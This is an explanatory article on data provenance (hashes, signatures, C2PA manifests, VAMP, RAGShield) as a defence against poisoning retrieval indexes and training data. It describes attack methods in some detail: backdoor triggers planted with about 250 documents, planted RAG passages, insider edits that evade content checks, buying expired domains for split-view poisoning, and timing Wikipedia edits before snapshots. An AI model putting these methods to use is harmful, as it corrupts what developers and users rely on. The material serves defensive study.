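# Data provenance as a defence against poisoning of retrieval indexes, fine-tuning sets and pretraining corpora

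## How data reaches a model, how it is poisoned, and what a provenance record says

Data provenance is the record of who supplied a piece of data, when, and what has happened to it since. It has become a security matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models depend on text from strangers. Developers train the models on text copied from the public web, and many systems also search a collection of documents before they answer. Anyone who can add text to the training data or the document collection has some chance of changing the answers. Security researchers call this poisoning, and provenance records are one proposed defence.

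The record has to cover changes in the data's form. IBM's definition, which RAND's *Data Provenance* adopts, includes the data's passage through "various processes and transformations". The part of provenance that covers those steps is called lineage.

Suppose a tax authority publishes a web page stating how much a person can earn in a year before owing income tax. The page can go into a retrieval index, which a system searches for passages while it answers. It can go into a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text a model first trains on. Or someone can turn it into examples for a fine-tuning set, the much smaller body of data developers use afterwards to shape the model's behaviour.

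### Into a retrieval index

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, works this way. Tax was among the subjects most in demand in its trials, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

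*GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes how a page reaches the chatbot's search index. When an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends a copy towards the index. A filter drops whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, which cuts a site of more than 700,000 pages to roughly 100,000. Software then splits each remaining page at its headings into passages called chunks, about seven to a page. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system converts a user's question in the same way, and the index returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's.

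The model receives only these chunks. If one chunk of the tax page gives the allowance and the next explains that people on high incomes lose it, a search that returns just one of them can produce a wrong answer from a correct page. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two features that help. The system gives the model each chunk with the page's description and the headings above the passage, and it adjusts the search ranking by document type so that more current and relevant guidance ranks higher. Both features rely on metadata, meaning facts about the page that someone kept when adding the text.

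### Into a pretraining corpus

A pretraining pipeline handles far more text and usually keeps less information about it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually complete account of the pipeline's steps. The team began with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, running to the end of 2024.

First, a text extraction program stripped out formatting code and kept the main text of each page. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compares three common extraction programs on the same archived pages, with the same filtering afterwards, and reports that different pages survive depending on the program.

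Rule-based filters then cut the Olmo collection from 252.6 billion documents to about 39 billion. They removed spam and adult sites on a blocklist, documents of extreme length, documents full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. These filters don't test accuracy, so a tax page with a wrong figure is as likely to pass as a correct one.

Most of the remaining cuts came from deduplication. The team removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, and then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. A last pass deleted long strings of text that recurred across the collection. The rule for choosing among near-copies matters for provenance, because the team kept the document that the crawler had fetched last from each cluster. Suppose a stranger copies the tax page to another domain and raises the allowance by £1,000, and the crawler reaches the copy after the original. The rule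 could then keep the altered page and discard the authority's own. *Olmo 3* reports no such case.

A dataset can merge duplicate texts and still record where and when each was found. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a German academic web dataset built by reducing 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts. Each text has a summary of the addresses and dates at which crawlers found it, with links to different versions from the same address. Other corpora keep less. *CORTEX* (2026) lists four large web datasets (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) as having no step for extracting metadata such as the publication date. Tax allowances can change from one year to the next, so an allowance recorded without its date is of little use.

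Finally, the developers choose a mixture of data and train the model on it. Classifiers sorted Olmo's web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and highly graded pages could enter the mixture more than once. The mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about three-quarters of them from Common Crawl. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. Afterwards, the tax page's influence is spread across weights that every other page has also changed, and the model does not contain the page as a document.

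### Into a fine-tuning set

After pretraining, a model mostly continues text. Developers make it useful as an assistant by training it further on example requests and answers. They often get these examples from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that an attacker could infiltrate them.

Software can also make the examples out of web pages. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) took about 18 million real questions and requests and turned them into templates by replacing the specific details with blanks. For every web document, a search finds templates that the document might answer. A small language model fills in the blanks and writes an answer, at least 80% of which must be text copied from the document. The tax page might yield a question about how much a nurse can earn before paying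 income tax, with the page's own sentence as the answer. Each document produces about three question-answer pairs on average.

The three researchers designed their pairs for pretraining a model from scratch, but the pairs have the format of a fine-tuning set, so the procedure also shows how an error on a web page can end up in one. Another model scores each pair and discards those below 4 out of 5. The scale measures whether the answer addresses the question, and in practice the step also removes answers with no basis in the source document. An answer that faithfully repeats a wrong allowance should therefore score well. The answer no longer looks like a web page, and unless the developers store the page's address with the pair, nobody can tell from the pair which site the figure came from.

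### Poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for attacks on a model during training and puts attacks through documents that a system reads while running in a separate class. Researchers who study RAG tend to call both poisoning. The wider usage is convenient because both kinds of attack work through data that the system takes in. In this sense, poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model that trains on it or retrieves it behaves as the attacker wants.

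A plain falsehood can be enough. In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put an article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that does not exist. He recounts the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Futurism reported that within a day Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his claims, but that Anthropic's Claude did not treat them as true. Germain had picked a subject on which little else had been published, whereas a false claim about a tax allowance would have to compete with many correct pages.

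A backdoor is harder to notice because the model learns from poisoned data to misbehave only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd word, appears in the input. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, built harmless backdoors to study them. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. Models trained on as few as 250 of these documents wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. An attacker might instead want a model that gives the wrong tax allowance only to users who mention a particular accountancy firm. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose such a model, because the testers would have to type the trigger by chance.

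Researchers often score an attack by its success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz gave a small model the five top-ranked passages for each of 100 questions, from retrieval results that included planted text. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 98 of the questions. The attacker had written five passages for each question, so this result doesn't show how often the model would answer wrongly when nobody had planted anything. Anthropic's gibberish experiment measured the randomness of the output instead, so comparing its results with the 98% makes little sense.

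How long the harm lasts depends on the stage at which the data is poisoned. A poisoned chunk in a retrieval index affects answers only while it is in the index, and only when the search returns it. It never changes the model's weights, so the operator can remove the poison by deleting the chunk and any cached material that depends on it.

Deleting the false tax page from a pretraining corpus after a model has trained on it helps only future models, because the page has already affected the trained model's weights. Further training may not remove the effect. NIST cites attacks in which a backdoor in a pretrained model survived later fine-tuning or safety training, although the attacker in those cases controlled the original model and so had more power than someone who plants web pages. Poison in a fine-tuning set also affects the weights, but the developer can return to the pretrained model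 and repeat fine-tuning without the bad examples, which takes less computing than repeating pretraining. The difference is large for Olmo 3, since building the base model took over 90% of the computing.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or text. SHA-256, for example, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one byte gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct another text with the same hash. If a dataset's publisher lists the hash of the tax page, anyone who downloads the page later can recompute it and see whether the content has changed. NIST recommends this check for datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, since an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace what it serves. Even an extra space breaks a match, and the HTML page, the extracted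 text and the chunks in an index all have different hashes, so somebody has to record which hash came from which. A hash on its own also proves little if the attacker can replace the published list along with the page.

A digital signature deals with that last problem. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the data and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. Someone who alters the page cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version without the private key. An attestation is a signed statement about data, such as its source, hash and time of collection. The tax authority could sign its own page, or a company that crawls the page could sign a statement that it received these bytes from the authority's address on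 a certain day. Both signatures would pass the check, but the company's signature is only evidence of what the company recorded.

A public key is a number, so the reader needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The chain of checks ends at a list of authorities that the reader's software already trusts. Joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and encourages organisations to use trusted certificate authorities for verification. Web browsers also use certificates to confirm that they have reached the tax authority's server. This check covers only the connection, so the page that a crawler saves has no signature from the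 tax authority unless the tax authority has added one.

### What the record contains, and what it leaves open

Kapelinski and Kreutz print a complete provenance record for one chunk in a retrieval index. Filled in for the tax page, its main fields would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the tax page | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk identifier | Page 42, chunk 3 | Locates the chunk in the index |
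| Source address | The page's web address | Gives the place of collection |
| Source identity | The tax authority | Groups everything one party supplied |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the chunk's exact bytes | Exposes later changes |
| Detector verdicts | "Benign" from two automated checks | Preserves the result of inspection at entry |
| Timestamp | Date and time of entry | Places the chunk before or after an incident |
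| Signer identity | The index operator's public key | Identifies who vouches for the record |
| Signature | Computed over the other fields | Exposes changes to the record |

The operator of the index signs the record, so the source identity is whatever the operator wrote down, and the record is only as reliable as the operator was careful and honest at the time. The signature alone does not tie the record to the text. Someone could attach a valid record to a different chunk, and only recomputing the hash would reveal the swap.

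Discussions of provenance often conflate five properties that a page can have separately: origin, integrity, lineage, trustworthiness of the source, and truth of the content.

Origin means who supplied the page. The origin of a copy of the tax page on a stranger's website is the stranger, even if the copy is completely accurate.

Integrity means that the data has not changed since someone signed or hashed it. If an employee with database access raises the stored allowance by £1,000, the chunk no longer matches its hash. But an integrity check can't detect changes made before the signing or hashing, so a page that an intruder altered on Monday and a collector signed on Tuesday will pass.

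Lineage covers the processing in between. If the extraction program drops a footnote limiting the allowance to a single tax year, the resulting chunk is misleading, even though the authority's page is genuine and unaltered and the chunk matches the hash taken after extraction. A record of the processing steps would not prevent this, but it would let an investigator find the step that dropped the footnote.

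Trustworthiness is a judgement about the source, and cryptography cannot establish it. Cryptography could show that Germain's hot dog article came from Germain's site and had not been tampered with, but not that the site was trustworthy. The judgement also depends on the subject, since a personal website is weak evidence about a championship but probably good evidence about what its owner has published.

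A provenance record does not establish that content is true. A tax authority can post last year's figure by mistake and sign the page. Every check, from origin to the standing of the source, would then pass even though the page is false. An attacker with an editor's password could do the same deliberately. According to the agencies' guidance, content credentials, which are signed provenance records attached to media files, do not by themselves let a consumer determine whether the content is "true". Kapelinski and Kreutz likewise write that their own signature certifies where a chunk came from, "not that it is safe".

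A model can also give a wrong answer from accurate pages. In May 2026 LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat, whose index holds only official pages (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). Asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said no. It left out the rule that generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, under which tax may well be due. The government's own tests had found 90% accuracy across all topics. Nothing in LITRG's account suggests an attack, so provenance checks on the pages would have found no problem.

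### Four uses and five views

An operator who holds provenance records can use them to refuse, weigh, trace or remove data. The pretraining pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) already does a crude form of refusal by blocking known malicious domains, which requires only the web address. GOV.UK Chat weighs data by ranking it by document type. To trace a bad answer, the operator works back to the chunk behind it and the party that supplied the chunk. The operator can then remove everything from that party, and a full source revocation also means refusing whatever the party sends later. Deletion takes effect at once in a retrieval index, but in a training set it affects only the next training run.

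Little research addresses this side of the problem, at least for retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, but only four mainly about protecting the knowledge base when text is added or tracing failures back to stored text.

People who work on poisoning disagree about where provenance helps most. Some think systems should refuse any content that lacks a valid signature from its publisher. Others think the collector should hash and sign data on arrival and guard it from then on. Some researchers regard the records mainly as a way to find and remove poison after an attack is discovered. Others would treat origin as evidence of varying strength, giving more weight to passages from better sources and banning few outright. Still others would focus on inspecting the text and the model's behaviour, wherever the data came from.

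## The view that unsigned content should be refused

Under the strictest policy, a system refuses any page that lacks a valid signature from a publisher the operator trusts, however harmless the page looks. People who favour this policy start by arguing that the obvious alternative, inspecting the text to judge whether it is poison, is weak.

Attackers can adapt to whatever inspection they face. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence for retrieval systems, gives examples. If a filter removes passages that a language model finds improbable, the attacker writes more fluently. If the system rewords each question so that passages tailored to the exact wording rank lower, the attacker targets the question's meaning. If the system fetches extra passages to dilute the poison, the attacker plants more. The paper proposes three different checks, one when a document enters the system, one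 when a search retrieves it and one when the model writes its answer. Together they cut attack success from 79% to 1% on 100 target questions. But the attacker in that test did not adapt to the checks, so the result is weak evidence that they would stop one who did.

Detectors also miss some poisoned data and flag some honest data, as Stokes, England and Kane pointed out in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021). A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest pages would flag about 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 pages behind GOV.UK Chat, and someone would have to check those pages or leave them out. A more lenient setting would reduce that work but let more poison through.

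*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can detect contradictions in the passages they retrieve and still act on the poisoned claim. This is a reason to keep poison out of the index rather than rely on the model to notice it. The paper's own remedy, however, is to control how information flows through the system, and it does not depend on publishers' signatures.

A signature check doesn't depend on how the text reads, so the software refuses even fluent poison unless the attacker has a trusted publisher's private key or has found a flaw in the cryptography. Stripping the signature from a genuine page and altering the page gains the attacker nothing, because the policy treats a missing signature like a bad one. The policy also wrongly refuses every honest page whose publisher doesn't sign.

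### Signed datasets

Stokes, England and Kane, all at Microsoft, set out an early form of this policy for machine learning. They observed that people copy training data widely but rarely protect it with more than a hash on a website. Their system, VAMP, adapts an earlier one called AMP, which Project Origin (an alliance of the BBC, CBC, Microsoft and the *New York Times*) was using to authenticate news images and video.

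In VAMP, the creator of a dataset computes hashes of the data and puts them in a signed manifest, a structured record that also identifies the dataset and anything it derives from. The training software gets a signed manifest too. Before training, the developer verifies each signature with the signer's public key, recomputes the hashes, and goes ahead only if everything matches. The developer then signs a manifest for the finished model, so users can check the file before they run it. The test data can also have a manifest, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide a problem by changing the test.

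Training software reads data in small batches, often going through the whole dataset several times. VAMP can store a hash for each batch, so the software can recheck the data as it reads. This would detect data swapped after the first check. But the hashes depend on the batch size, so developers who want to try several sizes need a set of hashes for each.

VAMP records lineage with pointers between manifests. The manifest of a fine-tuned model can point to the pretrained model, whose manifest points to the datasets used to train it. The system also writes each manifest, or its hash, to a shared log that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone is weak evidence of timing, since an attacker may have set the clock on the signer's computer.

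Stokes and colleagues describe a working implementation but no poisoning experiment, so it can't be judged by attack success rate. They assume that the operating systems, the VAMP service and the certificate authorities are all secure. Their conclusion covers only attacks in which the publisher can sign the dataset and someone tampers with it later, not poison already in the data at signing.

VAMP therefore suits a dataset that one organisation assembles and many people download. The researchers expected users to identify signers more easily than readers of online news could, because there are far fewer datasets and models than images and videos. Their reasoning applies to whole datasets but not to the billions of pages inside a web collection like Olmo 3's. A developer trying to keep poisoned pages out of such a collection by checking where each page came from would want a signature from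 the page's own publisher.

### How C2PA signs content

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard that publishers can use for this purpose. The standard at first covered mainly photographs, video and audio, but it now covers text too. C2PA (2026) sets out the procedure in version 2.3 of its technical specification. Suppose the tax authority's publishing software follows that procedure.

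The software first gathers assertions, which are statements about the page, such as when someone created it and what edits they made. One assertion must contain a hash of the page, which the standard calls a hard binding because it ties the record to this exact content. The hash can't cover a manifest stored inside the page, since the manifest contains the hash, so the assertion also lists a range of bytes to skip. Looser bindings, such as a fingerprint that still matches after small changes, can help someone find a lost manifest, but the standard forbids using them in place of the hash.

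Next, the software writes a claim, which puts each assertion and its hash in one of two lists, "created" or "gathered". The signer vouches only for the created assertions. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere, such as a person typing into a form. If the author's name is a gathered assertion, the signature shows that nobody has changed the name since signing, but the signer has not confirmed that it was right.

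The software then signs the claim with the signer's private key. This signature protects the page and the assertions as well as the claim. Changing the allowance on the page changes the page's hash, which then no longer matches the one in the assertion. An attacker could put the new hash in the assertion, but then the assertion would no longer match the claim, and changing the claim would invalidate the signature. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, or content credential.

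Pages often reuse other material. If the tax page includes a signed table from a statistics office, C2PA treats the table as an ingredient. The publishing software validates the table's manifest, records the result in an assertion, and should store a copy of that manifest with the new page's manifest. Someone who later finds an error in the table can trace it to the statistics office, which is lineage in the same sense as VAMP's pointers. A manifest can also cover a collection of files, and the specification's example is the folders of a training dataset. A contractor could use this to sign a batch of fine-tuning examples.

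### What a successful check means

Whoever receives the page runs a validator, a program that checks the assertions against the claim, verifies the signature, and checks the signer's certificate. It also checks any ingredients and recomputes the page's hash. If a trusted time-stamping service recorded the time of signing, the validator can confirm years later that the certificate was valid at that time.

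The specification defines three grades for a manifest:

| Grade | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Well-Formed | The manifest follows the format's rules |
| Valid | It is also unaltered since signing, with a signature that verifies and a certificate that was in date and has no known revocation |
| Trusted | The signer's certificate also leads back to an authority that the validator trusts, or the user has chosen to trust that certificate directly |

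An operator who wants to refuse poisoned content needs to require the highest grade. A stranger can generate a key, make a certificate for it and sign a page that states a false allowance. The manifest could then be Valid, because that grade doesn't require the signer to be known to anyone.

Even a Trusted manifest may not identify the publisher. C2PA keeps a default list of certificate authorities, but since version 2.0, released in January 2024, it has intended that list to cover certificates for hardware and software. An operator cannot tell from a certificate that identifies a make of camera or a publishing program whether the tax authority or a fraudster was using it. Validators can also use other lists and let users keep an address book of individual certificates they trust. An operator who wanted to admit only named publishers would probably have to compile such a list, and the standard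 leaves the operator to decide which publishers are trustworthy enough to include.

Suppose the tax authority is on the list and its page passes verification. The operator then knows that the holder of the authority's private key signed these statements and that nothing covered by the signature has changed since. The operator still doesn't know whether the allowance is correct. C2PA's principles exclude "value judgments" about whether provenance data is good or bad, and its trust model covers only the signer's identity.

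The result also depends on the software that creates and verifies manifests. C2PA's white paper on content credentials (2025) says its specifications set requirements for these programs and for the file format, but do not define how to implement them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Official tax guidance is arguably another such use.

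The C2PA standard does not require anyone to refuse unsigned content. It describes adoption as opt-in, and an operator who wanted to refuse it would have to add that rule.

### Attaching a manifest to text

Plain text has no room for the hidden extra data that a photograph's file format can hold, because everything in a plain text file is part of the text. C2PA announced support for plain text documents with version 2.3, dated December 2025 in its release history. Version 2.4 defines three ways to attach a manifest to text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* from Encypher, a company that describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification.

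**Invisible characters.** Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of the manifest as one selector and add the selectors to the end of the text. They can survive copying and pasting.

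To check the text, a validator removes the run, converts the remaining characters to a standard form and computes the hash. The conversion is needed because Unicode can store some characters in more than one way. For example, an é can be a single character or an e followed by an accent. Someone who copies only half the text will still get a mismatch.

According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another software library, the C2PA specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, object that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They accept that the scheme is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. A more practical danger for a training pipeline is that any cleaning step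 that deletes unusual invisible characters would turn a signed document into an unsigned one.

**Comment blocks.** The second method puts a block between two marker lines inside a comment, which is text the computer ignores when it runs a program. The block holds either the manifest itself or a web address where a validator can find it. *c2pa-structured-text* lists comment styles for formats including Python, JavaScript, SQL and Markdown. A Markdown document can also carry the block among the settings at the top of the file. The validator hashes the file's raw bytes, apart from the block, without converting them to a standard form, so a program that changes only the invisible characters at the ends of lines would break the match.

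**HTML elements.** The third method uses the head section of a web page, which holds information for the browser. The publisher can put the manifest in a script element there, or use a link element to give the address of a manifest stored elsewhere. Encypher marks the link as the preferred option. A page may have only one of these elements, and a validator reports a failure if it finds more than one. This method is the natural choice for the tax page.

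A publisher can also keep manifests in a separate repository, which C2PA's implementation guidance recommends for formats that can't hold them.

All these methods sign the page as the publisher released it, so the signature won't match the extracted text or the chunks. The operator therefore has to check the signature before any processing and keep a separate record linking each chunk to the verified page.

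The methods are also very new. The crawler fetched the web pages used for Olmo 3 in 2024 or earlier, before C2PA offered a way to embed a manifest in plain text.

### RAGShield, a test of signature checking

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies the policy to a retrieval index. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, is about government systems that answer questions about topics such as tax and benefits. Patil treats the index as the end of a supply chain, in which each document needs documentation of its provenance before it can enter.

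Each document must carry an attestation, which ties a hash of its content to a signature from its source. The system checks the hash and signature at entry and refuses documents whose attestation is missing or forged. It assigns trust levels to the sources of the documents it admits and gives passages from more trusted sources more weight in the search ranking.

Other layers handle documents with valid signatures. One compares each new document with the existing collection, checking for contradictions with sources at the "authoritative" level, claims that no other source supports, and numbers far from the expected values. The remaining layers add citations to answers and keep a log for auditors.

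Patil tested the system on 500 passages from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, with 200 queries and 63 attack documents from five tiers of attacker. The outsider had no valid signature, and the forger attached a false one. The insider had valid credentials. The adaptive attacker also had valid provenance, knew how the defence worked, wrote poison that closely resembled honest passages, and planted further documents to support it. The fifth tier was labelled "Phantom", and the entry checks blocked its documents too.

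The table gives the attack success rate for each attacker. The "signature layer" column shows the rate with only the entry checks, and the "content layer" column shows the rate with only the comparison with other documents.

| Attacker | No defence | Signature layer | Content layer | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
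| Phantom | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Signature checking stopped every attacker except those with valid credentials. Patil explains in a revised version of the paper that any insider who holds a signing key can change a number, sign the altered document and pass the check. The full system stopped these attackers in the main test because it also compared the claims in their documents with those in other sources. It flagged no honest documents.

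Patil then looked for an attack that would defeat the full system, and found one. An insider replaced 20 documents already in the index with copies that each had one number changed, such as 1788 to 1789. This attack succeeded on 17.5% of queries. The content layer checked only new documents and treated the altered ones as part of the collection it was protecting.

Patil proposes recording a hash of every document when the index goes live, so that the signature layer would detect any later change, and requiring a new attestation for every edit. An insider with the authority to approve edits could still add poisoned content.

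Patil found a related weakness by poisoning part of a collection before turning the defence on. With 2% of the documents poisoned, no attacks succeeded. At 5% the success rate was 5.7%, and from 10% upwards it was 12.9%. An operator who starts checking signatures on new documents still has the older, unchecked ones in the index, and the content layer may then compare new documents with poisoned ones.

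### How much the test shows

The results for the outsider and the forger follow almost directly from the rule, because a document that the system refuses never enters the index and the model can't repeat it. Whether the rule would work in a real government office depends on how well staff protect their keys, how quickly they revoke a stolen one, and how many honest publishers fail to sign. Patil simulated the signatures, so the experiment gives no evidence on any of these.

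The attacks were also weak. Without a defence, they succeeded on between 16 and 26 of the 200 queries, depending on the attacker. Patil cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious texts. A defence can't show much of an advantage when so few attacks succeed without one. With only 200 queries, a measured rate of 0% is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

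A bigger problem for the case for signatures is that the content layer also scored 0% against every attacker in the table, so adding signature checks to it produced no measurable gain. Signatures may well help against poison that fools the content layer, which is the situation their advocates have in mind, but none of the attacks in the main test fooled it.

The comparison with rival defences doesn't establish that unsigned content should be refused either. Patil tested RAGShield against simplified simulations of two of them, RobustRAG and RAGDefender, and acknowledges that the real systems might perform differently. The simulated RobustRAG and RAGShield both had a 0% attack success rate against insiders and adaptive attackers, although the paper concludes that RAGShield did better than both rivals against these attacks. RobustRAG uses no signatures. It has the model answer from each passage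 separately and then combines the answers, so that one poisoned passage has less influence.

Patil also worked through ten questions about taxes and benefits. In one, poisoned text raised a standard deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. All ten answers were wrong with the poisoned text and right once RAGShield had filtered it out. These examples illustrate the harm, but Patil assessed what a model would answer from each text and did not run the questions through a deployed system.

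RAGShield also relies on signatures that mostly do not exist yet. The US Government Publishing Office signs Federal Register documents, but most government documents have no comparable signature. Patil thinks extending the practice to other agencies requires investment rather than research. Until that happens, an operator who refused every page without its publisher's signature would have very little left to search. The operator could instead sign each page on arrival.

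## The view that data should be protected from the moment it is collected

A developer can sign a page on arrival without any help from the publisher. When the crawler fetches the tax authority's page, the developer signs an attestation of what arrived, and every later program that filters the page, splits it or turns it into question-answer pairs adds another. These attestations don't cover anything that happened to the page before the crawler fetched it. Supporters accept that gap because most publishers don't sign their pages and a developer can start protecting collected data straight away.

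Hashes taken when documents arrive would also detect the attack that got past the full RAGShield system, in which an insider altered documents already in the index.

Public training datasets have a similar weakness on a much larger scale. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get bad data into a training set, a step that many earlier papers had taken for granted. It describes two cheap methods and proposes a different defence against each.

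### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, with a caption for each image. Maintainers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so users must download them, sometimes years after the list was published. By then an address may serve something else. An attack that exploits this is called split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

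An attacker can change what an address serves by buying its domain. Owners effectively rent domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and every address under it. The researchers looked up the domains in each dataset and priced the ones for sale. The table gives some of their results, and the figures in the last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
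|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. Older datasets are generally more exposed, but a new one can be vulnerable when it is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and when it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

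The researchers bought six domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys domains controls the images but not the captions, which are part of the list. To make a model mistake a certain photograph for an apple, for example, the attacker picks 1,000 entries whose captions mention apples and whose domains are for sale, buys the domains, and serves the photograph for every entry. This worked for six of the ten labels they tested, and each attack used only 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made an image safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in about 90% of cases.

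A search for real attacks of this kind found none. Only one CC3M domain with more than ten images had both changed owners and begun to serve different images, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

Language models train largely on archives such as Common Crawl, which store the pages themselves and give every user the same copy. But the weakness could reappear in a retrieval index if its operator approved a set of websites once and then refetched their pages every month. If one of the domains lapsed, the index would take in whatever its new owner put there.

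### Hashes as a defence, and their price

A maintainer can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash beside each image's address. The download program hashes whatever it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. Owning the domain doesn't help an attacker produce a different image with the same hash, so the defence is complete as long as the maintainer is honest and computed the hash before the attack.

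Enforcing hashes can discard many harmless images, because even resizing or recompressing a picture breaks the match. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, among which the researchers' search found nothing worse than advertisements.

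Perceptual hashes, which stay much the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of the images. But they offer little protection, because an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match a given hash.

Developers who download everything once and keep the files avoid most of this problem, since they can hash their own copy and never need the website again. It mainly affects people who download pages from someone else's list. Hashes also suit a retrieval index poorly when the operator wants the latest version of each page, because a legitimate update, such as a new tax allowance, changes the hash just as tampering does.

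The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks.

By the paper's 2024 version, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four from LAION) had published hashes of the images. The researchers had also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes, and LAION-400M's maintainers made theirs optional. Publishing hashes also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, and of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

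### Editing just before a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, works on collections that publish regular copies of material anyone can edit. Wikipedia, the main example, forbids crawlers to copy the live site and instead releases a snapshot of the English edition twice a month, which developers use for training. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the copying program will reach an article can make the edit just beforehand, so that the snapshot keeps it even after volunteers undo it on the live site.

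It is easy to predict when a Wikipedia article will be copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia's operator, Wikimedia, publishes the starting time. Copying takes nearly a day, and several programs work through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace. If they reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, they will probably reach it about five hours into the next one. The researchers estimated that an attacker could, on average, make an edit within about an hour before the article is copied. About 32% of corrections take longer than that.

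The researchers calculated, article by article, that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They based this figure entirely on past edit histories and made no edits themselves. The estimate is cautious in assuming only one attempt per article, but it ignores the limits on rapid editing and the blocking of suspicious users, which would probably prevent an attack on that scale. Those limits would matter less to an attacker who wanted to change a few chosen articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

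Publishing a hash of the snapshot doesn't help here, because Wikimedia would compute the hash with the false edit already included, and every download would match. The defence therefore has to come before the snapshot is final.

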